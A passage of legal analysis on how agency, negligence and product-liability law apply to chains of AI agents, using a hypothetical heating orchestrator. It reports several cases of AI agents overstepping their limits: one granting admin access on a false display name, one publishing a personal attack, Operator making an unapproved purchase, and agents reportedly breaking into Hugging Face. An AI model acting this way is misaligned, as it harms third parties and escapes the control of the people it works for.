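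*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, considers whether software could count as a legal subagent if a company stood above it. Its example is an invented literary agency called LitAI, which assigns an AI agent to each new author. The author tells the AI agent to pitch a manuscript to hundreds of publishers. Under the subagency theory, LitAI would be the author's legal agent and the software would be LitAI's legal subagent. *Agents Aren't Agents* rejects this theory for two reasons. First, a legal subagent must be personally liable to the principal, which software cannot be. Second, a legal subagent must put the author's interests before LitAI's, but the developer's instructions to the software override the user's, partly for safety.

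Software may also fail to recognise whose interests it should serve. Cheong and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and others in which a false display name was enough to get administrator access from an AI agent. A subagent that takes its instructions from another AI agent has even less information about whom it should serve.

These objections rest on a broader one about control. Agency law assumes a principal who directs an agent, but according to *Agents Aren't Agents*, at least four parties direct an AI agent: the company that trains the model, the host that sets its system instructions, the developer that adds prompts and tools, and the user who makes a request. Cheong and colleagues conclude that none of the companies fits the role of legal agent on its own. The user has no contract with most of them and cannot see or change much of what they do.

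This describes the industry well, but it does not rule out agency. A human contractor follows the boiler manufacturer's manual, her trade association's code and the building regulations, and she is still somebody's agent. Agency requires a principal with a right of control, and that right can exist alongside other people's influence. The absence of a person in the middle is a harder objection to answer.

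### Who could take the orchestrator's place

The simplest fix is for courts to leave the orchestrator out of the chain of agency and treat the subagent's act as the deployer's own, as they have done with chatbots' statements. Contract law already does something similar under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted. Under the Act, two programs can form a contract between the parties that use them, even if no human knew what the programs were doing.

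In the heating case, the manager would then have turned off the heat using two pieces of software, and the tenant would not need to find out which one went wrong. That is the best result for the tenant but hard on the manager, who would also be liable for defects in a subagent the manager never chose and cannot inspect. Gabison and Xian object that holding only the orchestrator liable gives nobody a reason to improve the subagents. The objection also applies when the deployer pays in the orchestrator's place, unless the deployer can pass the cost on.

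A court could instead focus on the company that provides the subagent, which can make agreements, owe duties and pay damages. If an employee of the manager had ordered the same service from the company by telephone, the company would probably have been an independent contractor, and the manager would not usually be liable for its carelessness. Yao also points to independent-contractor law, along with control and the scope of authorisation, for cases in which an AI agent chooses how to pursue a user's broad goal.

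A hypothetical from Gabison and Xian shows this approach at its best, because few people would find the result unfair. Peter pays a company called ABC to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. ABC's AI system books one company for the flight and another, Drone Delivery, for the last stretch, with the companies' AI systems making all the arrangements among themselves. A drone malfunctions and drops the package on Victoria, who sues Peter and all three companies. Gabison and Xian leave the outcome open. If a court treated the carriers as independent contractors, Drone Delivery would be the main defendant. ABC would be liable if it had been careless itself or had controlled how the drones flew, and Peter would almost certainly owe nothing.

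The approach works well there because the company at the end of the chain had the malfunction. In the heating case, the subagent followed its instructions and the orchestrator made the mistake. Calling the subagent's provider an independent contractor would protect the manager only from liability for the provider's faults, and the provider committed none. It would not change who is liable for the orchestrator's error. The classification would matter if the subagent had ignored a temperature sensor in the flat. The tenant could then sue the provider, and possibly the landlord too, because courts in some states, including California, hold that a landlord cannot delegate to a contractor its duty to keep rented premises safe.

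The orchestrator's developer is the remaining candidate for the role of appointing agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* reaches a similar conclusion about LitAI, arguing that the only plausible legal agent is the company that provides the AI agent, and that this company must take full responsibility for what the software does. In the heating case, the orchestrator's developer would take the managing agent's place and the company behind the building-control subagent would be its legal subagent, so the manager would again have someone to claim against. The idea is not far-fetched, since the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a software vendor was its customers' agent.

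A developer can be a legal agent only if it consents to the role. A developer that runs its orchestrator as a service and advertises it as a building manager comes close to consenting, but one that licenses the software and never hears of the heating task does not.

Even a developer that qualifies can limit its responsibility by contract. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that terms of service often cap liability and require arbitration, and that courts generally enforce changes to an agent's duties if the principal consented. Statutes limit this freedom for estate agents, lawyers and some other professions, but not for most work AI agents do.

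Developers nonetheless see claims of some kind as a real possibility. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) quotes a risk disclosure that Anthropic made before its share offering, in which the company warned that it may face claims for harm from its agents' autonomous actions "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

Treating the developer as the original agent would help the manager recover the $100,000 after paying it, but would not help the tenant get it in the first place. Under a rule like California's, the original agent is not liable to third parties for its subagent's acts. To recover directly from the developer, the tenant would have to show that the developer was careless or sold a defective product.

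A court could use different repairs for different purposes. When the tenant sues, it could treat the subagent's act as the manager's own, and then let the manager recover from the orchestrator's developer or the subagent's provider, depending on whose system failed. This would come closest to what happens in a chain of human agents, but the manager's recovery would depend heavily on terms that the developer wrote.

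### Did the deployer authorise the delegation?

The analysis so far rests on the assumption that the orchestrator was entitled to appoint a subagent. By default, the common law does not allow an agent to do this, a rule expressed in the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare* ("a delegate cannot delegate"). The rule protects a principal who chose an agent for her judgement from having to rely on a stranger's instead.

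Courts have long made exceptions for acts that require no particular judgement. In the 1857 Illinois case *Eldridge v. Holway*, the court observed that many of an agent's tasks "may as well be done by one person as another". It limited the maxim to cases where substitution might harm the principal's interests.

California has a closed list. Under Civil Code section 2349, an agent whom the principal has not forbidden to delegate may do so in four cases only:

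- the act is purely mechanical;
- the agent cannot do it and the subagent lawfully can;
- delegation is the usage of the place;
- the principal has specially authorised it.

Blycha and colleagues point out that none of this governs an orchestrator directly, because an orchestrator is not legally an agent. They add that the reason for the rule may apply more strongly to software, which can create subagents at machine speed, and more of them than any principal could review. A court deciding whether a deployer had accepted a subagent would probably still ask much the same questions.

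The easiest case is express permission, as when the manager switches on a setting that lets the orchestrator use outside AI agents, or approves a list of them. Disputes would then be about how far the permission went. In discussing the Davos sponsorship, Yao asks whether the interface gave the user a meaningful chance to check a major commitment before the AI agent made it, and the same question applies to delegation. A prompt that names the provider, the task and the price is much better evidence of consent than a sentence in the terms of service.

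More often, the permission has to be inferred from the task. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail without naming a carrier. The agent has implied authority to choose one because the job requires it. That authority has limits, and an agent who spends $150 when the principal allowed $100 must pay the extra $50.

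By the same reasoning, a manager who asks software that isn't connected to the boilers to lower heating bills must expect it to use something that is. This fits California's exception for acts the agent cannot perform. But an orchestrator can do very little without other software, so the exception could apply so often that the rule rarely would.

A sensible limit would separate carrying out a decision from making it. Closing a valve is mechanical and any competent service can do it, but deciding whether somebody lives in a flat calls for judgement, which is what the maxim protects. In the heating case, the orchestrator made that decision itself and delegated only the closing of the valve, so the delegation was probably authorised even though the decision was bad.

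The hardest case is one where nothing was said about appointing subagents and the subagent is a stranger. An orchestrator may find a provider's agent card while the task is running and send work to a company that nobody at the manager's firm has heard of. Nineteenth-century banks raised a similar problem. When a customer handed a bank a bill payable in a distant city, the bank would forward it to a correspondent there. If the correspondent bungled the collection, courts had to decide who bore the loss.

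In New York, the first bank was liable for its correspondent's mistakes, while in Massachusetts it only had to choose the correspondent carefully. The US Supreme Court followed the New York rule in *Exchange National Bank v. Third National Bank* (1884), but the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states later adopted, generally relieves a bank of liability for another bank's default.

Neither side of that dispute thought the customer had to approve the correspondent by name, because everyone knew that a bank could not collect in another city by itself. If it becomes equally well known that orchestrators hire other companies' AI agents, a deployer's silence about a particular one will matter little. The practice may already be that well known in software development. It would be harder to prove that a property manager in 2026 expected its heating program to hire other companies' agents.

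Under section 2350 of the California Civil Code, an agent who employs a subagent without authority becomes that subagent's principal, and the original principal "has no connection" with the subagent. This rule makes sense for people, because a managing agent who hires help without permission should be responsible for it. Applied literally to an orchestrator, the rule would make a computer program the principal of a company. The provider would have no one to bill, and the deployer would benefit from never mentioning delegation.

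Apparent authority solves the billing problem in many cases. A provider can hold the manager to a deal if the provider reasonably believed that the orchestrator had authority to make it, and that belief came from something the manager did, such as giving the orchestrator its payment credentials. The tenant cannot rely on apparent authority, because the tenant had no belief about anyone's authority, but should not need to. The London omnibus company could not escape liability by forbidding its drivers to race. Similarly, the fact that a deployer never permitted a subagent should not let it escape liability, as long as using one was a way of doing the assigned work.

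A principal's liability may depend more on its own conduct than on whether it permitted its AI agent to appoint others. Gabison and Xian argue that a principal that chooses an unsuitable AI agent risks a claim for negligent selection. If that agent then chooses others, they think a claim for negligent supervision is more likely, because the principal did not make the later choices but could have monitored them.

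### AI agents that create other AI agents

An orchestrator can create new AI agents as well as hire outside ones. Blycha and colleagues call any AI agent that another one creates a "replicant", whether it is a helper that disappears when the task is done or a copy that goes on working. A "collection" is an AI agent and all the others acting under authority derived from it. They compare creating a replicant with setting up a subsidiary. A company has to register its subsidiary, which then has its own directors and legal identity. But an AI agent can create replicants with no public record of who is behind them, and the person legally responsible may not know that they exist.

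Subagency is in some ways easier to analyze with replicants than with outside providers. No second company is involved that might be an independent contractor, so a court has little reason to treat a temporary helper as separate from the orchestrator. The practical difficulty is that the helper may no longer exist when someone asks what it did and on whose instructions.

Blycha and colleagues propose a system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) to create that record in advance. Each AI agent would be registered to a legal person and carry a machine-readable mandate specifying whether it may delegate and how far. A separate program would check each proposed act against the mandate and block any act outside it. A new subagent would receive credentials no broader than those of the AI agent that created or instructed it, and revoking that agent's credentials would also cut off every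 subagent below it.

This would replace guesses about implied permission with a document. It is still a proposal from people developing the system, whose simulations were unfinished when they published it. They acknowledge that a copy of an openly available model run on private hardware would escape registration, and that other parties' only recourse would be to refuse to deal with it.

An orchestrator that stays within its mandate can also cause harm if it acts on wrong facts. The manager could have allowed the orchestrator to send valve commands only to three approved providers. If it had sent one of them a command for a flat it had wrongly classed as empty, the delegation would have been properly authorised, but the pipes would still have burst.

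## Negligence: the deployer's and the developers' own lack of care

Even if the managing firm approved every subagent by name, it may have been careless in what it let the orchestrator do. A negligence claim concerns the defendant's own failings, so the tenant no longer has to show that software can be an employee or appoint anyone. The tenant does have to identify people who took too little care. At the firm, that may be the employee who typed "cut the heating costs" and went home. If a court finds her careless, the firm is liable for her negligence under ordinary respondeat superior, because she is a human employee who was doing her job.

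### Who owed the tenant a duty

A duty of care should be easy to establish because the tenant's loss is physical. The manager ran the building's heating, and the two developers supplied the software that controlled it. All three could foresee that a mistake might leave somebody without heat. The supplier of the occupancy records probably owed a duty too, if it knew that customers used them to decide which flats to heat.

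Duty is more contested when a human user uses the software to cause harm. Ramakrishnan cites American Law Institute commentary that courts are cautious about holding sellers responsible for harm their customers cause. A car dealer, for example, has no duty to find out whether a buyer holds a valid licence, although some buyers will drive badly. OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. The developers in the heating case could hardly make that argument, because they sold the software to run a building and their customer used it for that purpose.

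### Careless acts, and whether they mattered

For each careless act, the tenant must also prove factual cause, usually by showing that the loss would not have happened without it.

| Defendant | Possible lack of care | It caused the loss only if |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Chose an unsuitable orchestrator | a suitable one would have classed the flat correctly |
| Manager | Set a vague goal | a precise one would have changed what the orchestrator did |
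| Manager | Gave it control of every valve | narrower permissions would have kept this flat warm |
| Manager | Required no confirmation | the person confirming would have caught the mistake |
| Manager | Did not monitor the result | somebody would have seen the temperature fall in time |
| Orchestrator's developer | Put weak limits on delegation | a stronger limit would have blocked this instruction |
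| Orchestrator's developer | Tested the software poorly | better tests would have exposed this kind of mistake |
| Orchestrator's developer | Gave no warning about occupancy errors | the manager would have read the warning and acted on it |
| Subagent's developer | Let any customer turn heating off completely in a frost | a minimum temperature would have saved the pipes |

The vague goal may not have mattered, though it is the most obvious thing to criticise. If the employee had written the more careful instruction "cut the heating costs, but never turn off the heat in an occupied flat", it would have changed nothing, because the orchestrator had classed the flat as empty. An instruction to keep every flat above 5°C, occupied or not, would have saved the pipes, so the tenant's lawyer should concentrate on the missing temperature limit.

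The manager would be taking a risk by arguing that a confirmation step would have been useless too because an employee who receives thirty requests a day approves them all without reading them. Courts compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care, which would include reading the request.

Causation would be simpler in a real case that Yao describes. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an AI agent had written and published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The operator had reportedly given the agent minimal prompts and broad freedom to find bugs, propose changes, reply to other programmers and blog, and had not reviewed the post. Anyone who read the post before publication would have seen that it was a personal attack.

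The standard of reasonable care is less settled for developers. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers would build AI agents that check the user's constraints, disclose uncertainty, ground their actions while running and keep logs. An orchestrator built this way might have told the employee that the flat was only probably empty and asked her before continuing.

It may also be difficult to prove that the developer's testing was poor. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the big AI companies founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, which depend on those companies for access to their models. Experts who could explain to a jury what good testing looks like may therefore be reluctant to testify against the companies. A claimant can sometimes do without such evidence under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"),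 which allows a jury to infer carelessness from the accident alone. The standard example is a barrel of flour that falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. But one version of the doctrine requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which is hard to show when a customer configures and runs the software.

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that courts recognise a malfunction rule. Under it, a claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness by showing that a model clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, or did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Turning off the heat in an occupied flat during a frost seems to qualify. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that the occupancy records were at fault.

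### Choosing, supervising and entrusting

Negligent selection means giving someone a job without reasonably checking that they are fit for it. Negligent supervision means failing to keep a reasonable watch on someone whose conduct the defendant ought to control. In both cases, the employer is liable for its own carelessness, so a firm can be liable for choosing an incompetent contractor even when it isn't vicariously liable for what the contractor does.

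Courts developed these rules for people but can apply them to software with little change. A firm that picks an unsuitable boiler, or never inspects it, is careless under the general rule. Treating the orchestrator as an instrument helps the tenant here, because many courts require a claimant who alleges negligent hiring to show that the employee committed a tort, and no such requirement applies to an instrument.

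These claims usually depend on what the defendant knew. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, even though the loss was purely financial. According to Ramakrishnan, the majority stressed that the employee's past behaviour should have alerted the bank to the risk of fraud. Ramakrishnan would extend the majority's reasoning to developers whose AI agents commit fraud.

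In the heating case, the orchestrator's record is the equivalent of past behaviour. If it had already turned off the heat in an occupied flat in November and the manager left it running unchanged, a claim over a second mistake in January would be strong. If January's mistake was the first in three winters, the tenant would have to show that the manager should have expected such errors from the start. Nobody can read every message an orchestrator exchanges with its subagents, so reasonable supervision probably means setting an alarm for something measurable, such as a flat's temperature falling to 4°C.

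Negligent entrustment means handing something dangerous to a person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Lending a car to a drunk friend is the usual example. *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026, applies the idea to an account with an AI company.

According to Edelson PC's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the former boyfriend of the claimant, Doe, was a 53-year-old entrepreneur who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT heavily for months. He came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. He also had ChatGPT generate dozens of clinical-looking reports about Doe's psychology, which he sent to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it. OpenAI reviewed and upheld the deactivation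 but restored the account the next day. In November, Doe told OpenAI that he was stalking her and using ChatGPT to do it. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, according to the complaint, did nothing. His threats grew worse, and he was under arrest by late January 2026.

The entrustment claim relies on OpenAI's control over the account and its knowledge of this particular user. A company that runs software as a service can learn that a customer is dangerous and end that customer's access the same day, whereas a car dealer usually knows little about a buyer and cannot take the car back after the sale. A court could therefore hold that OpenAI had a duty to a woman who had named her stalker and asked for help, but that it has no general duty to screen its users.

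These are still allegations, and Doe hasn't seen the man's chat logs. The complaint quotes one conversation title, "Fetal suffocation calculation". In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that it refers to the man's theories about sleep apnea in pregnancy, not to plans for violence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. The order did not decide whether OpenAI had been negligent. Volokh also sees serious free-speech problems in a court cutting off a man who was not a party to the case, although OpenAI could lawfully have done so on its own.

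Negligent entrustment does not cover the manager's decision to give an orchestrator control of the heating, because an orchestrator is not a person. It might apply if the manager gave an untrained employee an account that could shut down every boiler. It might also apply to the subagent's provider if tenants had complained to the provider that the manager's account kept turning off heat in occupied flats, and the provider suspended the account and then restored it without changes. Those facts would be quite close to what Doe alleges.

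### How much care the job required

A common way to decide whether a precaution was worth taking comes from Learned Hand, the judge who also wrote the decision on tugboat radios. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

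B < P × L

Suppose it would cost the manager $2,000 a year to have an employee phone or knock before the heat goes off in any flat. Without this step, there is a 5 percent chance each year of a $100,000 loss like the tenant's. The expected loss is 0.05 × $100,000, or $5,000 a year. That is more than the $2,000 the manager would save, so leaving out the step is careless. If the chance were below 2 percent, the expected loss would be less than $2,000, and leaving out the step would not be careless.

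This calculation assumes that the confirmation step would prevent every such loss. If it prevented only 60 percent of them, it would save $3,000 a year and still be worth its cost, but at 30 percent it would not be. A minimum-temperature setting costs almost nothing, so leaving it out would be careless even if P were tiny. A claimant should usually look for the cheapest precaution that would have worked.

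P is difficult to estimate. Suppose the orchestrator reviews 40 flats a week for 25 weeks each winter, or 1,000 decisions a year. If it wrongly classes an occupied flat as empty once in 10,000 decisions, and half of those mistakes coincide with a hard frost, pipes burst once in 20,000 decisions, a yearly probability of about 5 percent. The 2 percent threshold corresponds to one burst in 50,000 decisions.

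The manager cannot tell from its own experience which of these rates is the true one. A statistical rule of thumb is that if no failures occur in *n* trials, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. One winter of 1,000 decisions without a burst pipe shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below 1 in 50,000, the manager would need 150,000 decisions without an accident, which would take 150 years. A developer with 150 similar customers could collect the same evidence in one winter if it gathered the data and didn't change the model in the meantime.

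This strengthens the case against the developer. Ignorance is no excuse if a reasonable company would have investigated, so a developer that could have estimated P cheaply may have been careless if it didn't, or if it didn't tell its customers the result. But there are no data to collect on a kind of behaviour that no one has seen before, so a court can only make a rough judgement about the broader risk that new software will sometimes turn off the wrong flat's heat. Hand accepted in an earlier case that nobody can really put numbers on these factors. Most juries never see the formula and instead decide what a reasonable person would have done.

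Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. A test that reveals a high probability of harm makes the product safer only if the developer acts on the result, which may also give a later claimant evidence. Judging developers by what they should have known reduces the incentive to avoid testing but does not remove it, because a claimant may struggle to prove what a test would have found if it was never run.

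### How specifically the harm must be foreseeable

Besides factual cause, the tenant must show proximate cause, a close enough connection between the negligence and the harm. Much depends on how specifically the court describes the harm. The manager could argue that nobody would have predicted this particular mistake about this particular flat. The tenant could reply that anybody would expect automated heating software to turn off the heat in the wrong flat sooner or later.

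Yao thinks AI agents make the foreseeability requirement hard to apply, because a developer can't predict a particular error and a user can't predict the route the agent will take to a vague goal. Yao credits Lior with one answer, which is to ask only whether failures of the same general kind were foreseeable. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care but says it does not settle how to divide fault between several parties.

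Courts have dealt with similar arguments about physical accidents. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because burns were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid and set off a chemical reaction that nobody had known was possible. The liquid erupted and burned a worker, who lost his claim because only a splash had been foreseeable.

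The heating case is much closer to *Hughes*, because anyone would expect frozen pipes when the heat goes off in winter. It would be closer to *Doughty* if the orchestrator had cut costs by emailing forged eviction notices to the tenants so that their flats really would be empty. The manager may have been careless to let it send emails at all, but a court could find that forged notices were not among the dangers that made that permission careless.

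Unexpected behavior by AI agents becomes foreseeable once people have heard of similar incidents. The first operator whose agent publishes an attack on a stranger may plausibly claim not to have foreseen it, but after several such incidents an operator no longer will. Developers have also lacked that excuse since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

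### Whether the software's act excuses the people behind it

A defendant may also argue that a later event was a superseding cause, which relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. The manager could point to the orchestrator's choice of flat, and the orchestrator's developer could point to the subagent that closed the valve.

Neither argument should succeed in the heating case. Courts do not usually treat a later event as a superseding cause if the risk of that event is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Confirmation is needed because the orchestrator may choose the wrong flat, so it would make little sense for that mistake to excuse the manager. The argument that the subagent's act was superseding is even weaker, because the act was only the next step in carrying out the instruction.

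The argument is better when a person intervenes. Suppose the software alerted the manager's employee that the flat had fallen to 4°C, and she dismissed the alert without reading it. The orchestrator's developer would argue that her carelessness was the real cause. But people often ignore alerts, and one person's ordinary carelessness rarely excuses those who were careless earlier. Usually both are liable and share the loss. The developer would have a much stronger defence if she had seen that the tenant was at home and left the heat off to drive the tenant out.

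### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, rules out one version of this argument. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used the system from blaming the software's autonomy, so the manager couldn't answer the tenant's claim by saying that the orchestrator had decided for itself.

The legislature acted mostly as a precaution. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's state senators, found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this defence, and cited Air Canada's failed attempt to blame its chatbot. The technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would use it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to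 clarify the point, and the governor signed it in October.

The final text lets defendants present any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The manager could still argue that a phone call would not have prevented the loss, that nobody could have foreseen this kind of mistake, or that the supplier of the occupancy records was partly to blame.

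A defendant cannot escape liability simply because the orchestrator acted by itself, but can apparently still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. These arguments can be hard to separate. The most sensible reading is that a defendant may use the software's independence only as part of an argument about what people could have known and prevented. The words "person or entity" also suggest that a jury could not assign 60 percent of the fault to the orchestrator, because software is presumably neither, and the jury would have to assign that share to a company or a human.

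AB 316 does not make anybody liable, and the tenant must still prove carelessness and causation. Srinivasan adds that when several companies' systems interact, the statute does not specify which company loses the defence. The manager and the orchestrator's developer clearly cannot blame the orchestrator. But the text does not clearly stop the orchestrator's developer from blaming the subagent, which it neither built nor modified and arguably never used.

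### When everyone took reasonable care

Suppose the manager did telephone the flat, but the tenant was in the shower and missed the call. The occupancy records came from a reputable supplier, both developers had tested their software thoroughly, and the temperature alarm failed that night. If everyone involved took reasonable care, nobody is liable in negligence, and the tenant bears the $100,000 loss.

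Careful users and developers may still cause harm quite often. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents pose to third parties. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, gives the example of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission in February 2025. The reporter had logged it into his grocery account, but OpenAI's safeguards against unapproved purchases also failed. Haykel concludes that AI agents may cause harm even without grossly negligent design. This does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care, because a design can be negligent without being grossly negligent.

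The Hand formula shows why some people regard this as a gap. Suppose confirmation cost $6,000 a year instead of $2,000, while the expected loss remained $5,000. The manager could then skip it without being negligent. Skipping it is cheaper overall, but the manager saves $6,000 while its tenants, who had no say, bear the expected loss of $5,000. The formula also does not account for the scale of use. If the manager ran ten buildings this way, with reasonable care in each, it would expose ten times as many tenants to the risk and still owe them nothing.

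The opposing argument starts from the Law Commission's point that much of the harm people do to each other also goes uncompensated. A driver who has a sudden, unforeseeable heart attack is usually not liable for the crash. Tenants can insure their belongings, and even if the manager had to pay for their losses, it would not prevent those that cost more to prevent than they are worth. Ramakrishnan adds that AI models benefit people who never pay the developer. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet. Making the developer pay for the theft even if it had been careful could discourage it from offering a service that helps many honest students.

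That argument is persuasive for the developer of a general-purpose model, but less so for the manager, who keeps most of what the orchestrator saves on heating. It is hard to see why the tenants should then bear the losses, and some proposals for strict liability would shift them to the company that benefits. Even without strict liability, negligence may shift some of these losses as mistakes become better known and precautions cheaper, because conduct that was once reasonable can become careless, but that would not help a tenant whose pipes burst because of a mistake nobody had seen before.

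## Product liability: defects in the orchestrator, the model or the subagent

A tenant who cannot prove that anyone was careless may still have a claim against a company that sold a defective product. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law, published in 1998, that company can be the maker, a wholesaler or a retailer, and the injured person need not have bought anything. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), California's Supreme Court held that strict liability also protects people in a car hit by someone else's defective car.

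The possible defendants in a product liability claim are the orchestrator's developer, the company that supplied the underlying model and the subagent's developer. The building manager is not one of them, because it used the orchestrator but did not sell it.

### What counts as a defect

US law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked bottle. The seller is liable for it even if the maker was careful. A design defect affects every unit, because the design itself is unsafe. A warning defect is the lack of a reasonable warning that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

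Manufacturing defects are rare in software because copies are normally identical. If a corrupted update erased the list of tenants from the manager's copy of the orchestrator, that copy would probably have a manufacturing defect. A mistake by an intact copy is harder to classify this way. The developer did not want the orchestrator to class an occupied flat as empty, but the software that did so was exactly what the developer had released.

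Courts use two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited this test to failures that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors don't need an expert to know that the heat should stay on in an occupied flat during a frost. But the developer would reply that jurors don't know how reliably software can tell whether a flat is occupied, and a judge might well agree and apply the other test.

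The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits. In many states, the claimant must also identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented or reduced the harm. In California, under a jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, claimants need only prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design.

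Suppose the safer design is an orchestrator that keeps every flat at 5°C or above unless a person confirms that the pipes are drained. It costs the developer $50,000 to build and adds $200 a year to each customer's heating bill. With 150 customers, that comes to $80,000 in the first year. If each customer's building has the same 5 percent yearly chance of a $100,000 loss as in the negligence calculation, the expected losses are 150 × $5,000, or $750,000. Even if the limit prevented only a fifth of those losses, it would save $150,000, and the design without it would fail the test.

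This is very close to the Hand formula, and Ramakrishnan observes that risk-utility liability resembles negligence although lawyers call it strict. It still helps the tenant, who does not have to show who at the developer should have thought of a temperature limit, and can also hold liable a reseller that could not have known about the fault.

### Whether software is a product

Product liability can help the tenant only if the software is a product. The 1998 restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things, such as electricity, if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites a note by the restatement's drafters that numerous commentators wanted courts to include software.

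Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like instruments, and suggested that software that fails to do its intended job might also be a product. The occupancy records in the heating case fall somewhere between the book and the charts, though a live feed that a building's controls act on seems closer to a chart.

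The leading case on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those for product liability. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages and the human mannerisms of its characters, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She relied partly on a Florida case in which the claimant blamed a crash on a defect in the Lyft app that had distracted the driver.

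The National Law Review notes that the judge refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her reasoning in that case.

Her distinction should favour the tenant. Most chatbot cases concern words that influenced somebody, so the companies can argue that the claim is really about ideas. The heating orchestrator sent a command that closed a valve, without needing to influence anyone.

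Courts disagree about other software. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025. In the litigation over social media addiction, a federal judge in California held in 2023 that certain platform features were products. A state judge there held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims to continue. A California jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 did not resolve the conflict because, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the jury found the companies negligent.

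Claimants suing over ChatGPT often plead both design tests. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a recurring complaint about "sycophancy", a model's tendency to affirm whatever the user says. Several of the 2026 orders in these lawsuits are procedural. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the San Francisco Superior Court considered whether to coordinate suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco, and it did not decide that ChatGPT is a product by giving them that title. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a case in favor of a related one in state court, a ruling about which court should hear the dispute.

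A developer that runs the orchestrator on its own servers could also argue that it provides a service rather than a product. But courts have long applied strict liability to some companies that never transfer ownership. *Price v. Shell Oil* (1970), for example, applied it to a company that leased out a fuel truck with a faulty ladder. A subscription to standard software looks more like such a lease than like a consultant's advice about a particular building.

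### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could remove the doubt by statute. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared that right to parents' existing right to sue the maker of a defective toy car.

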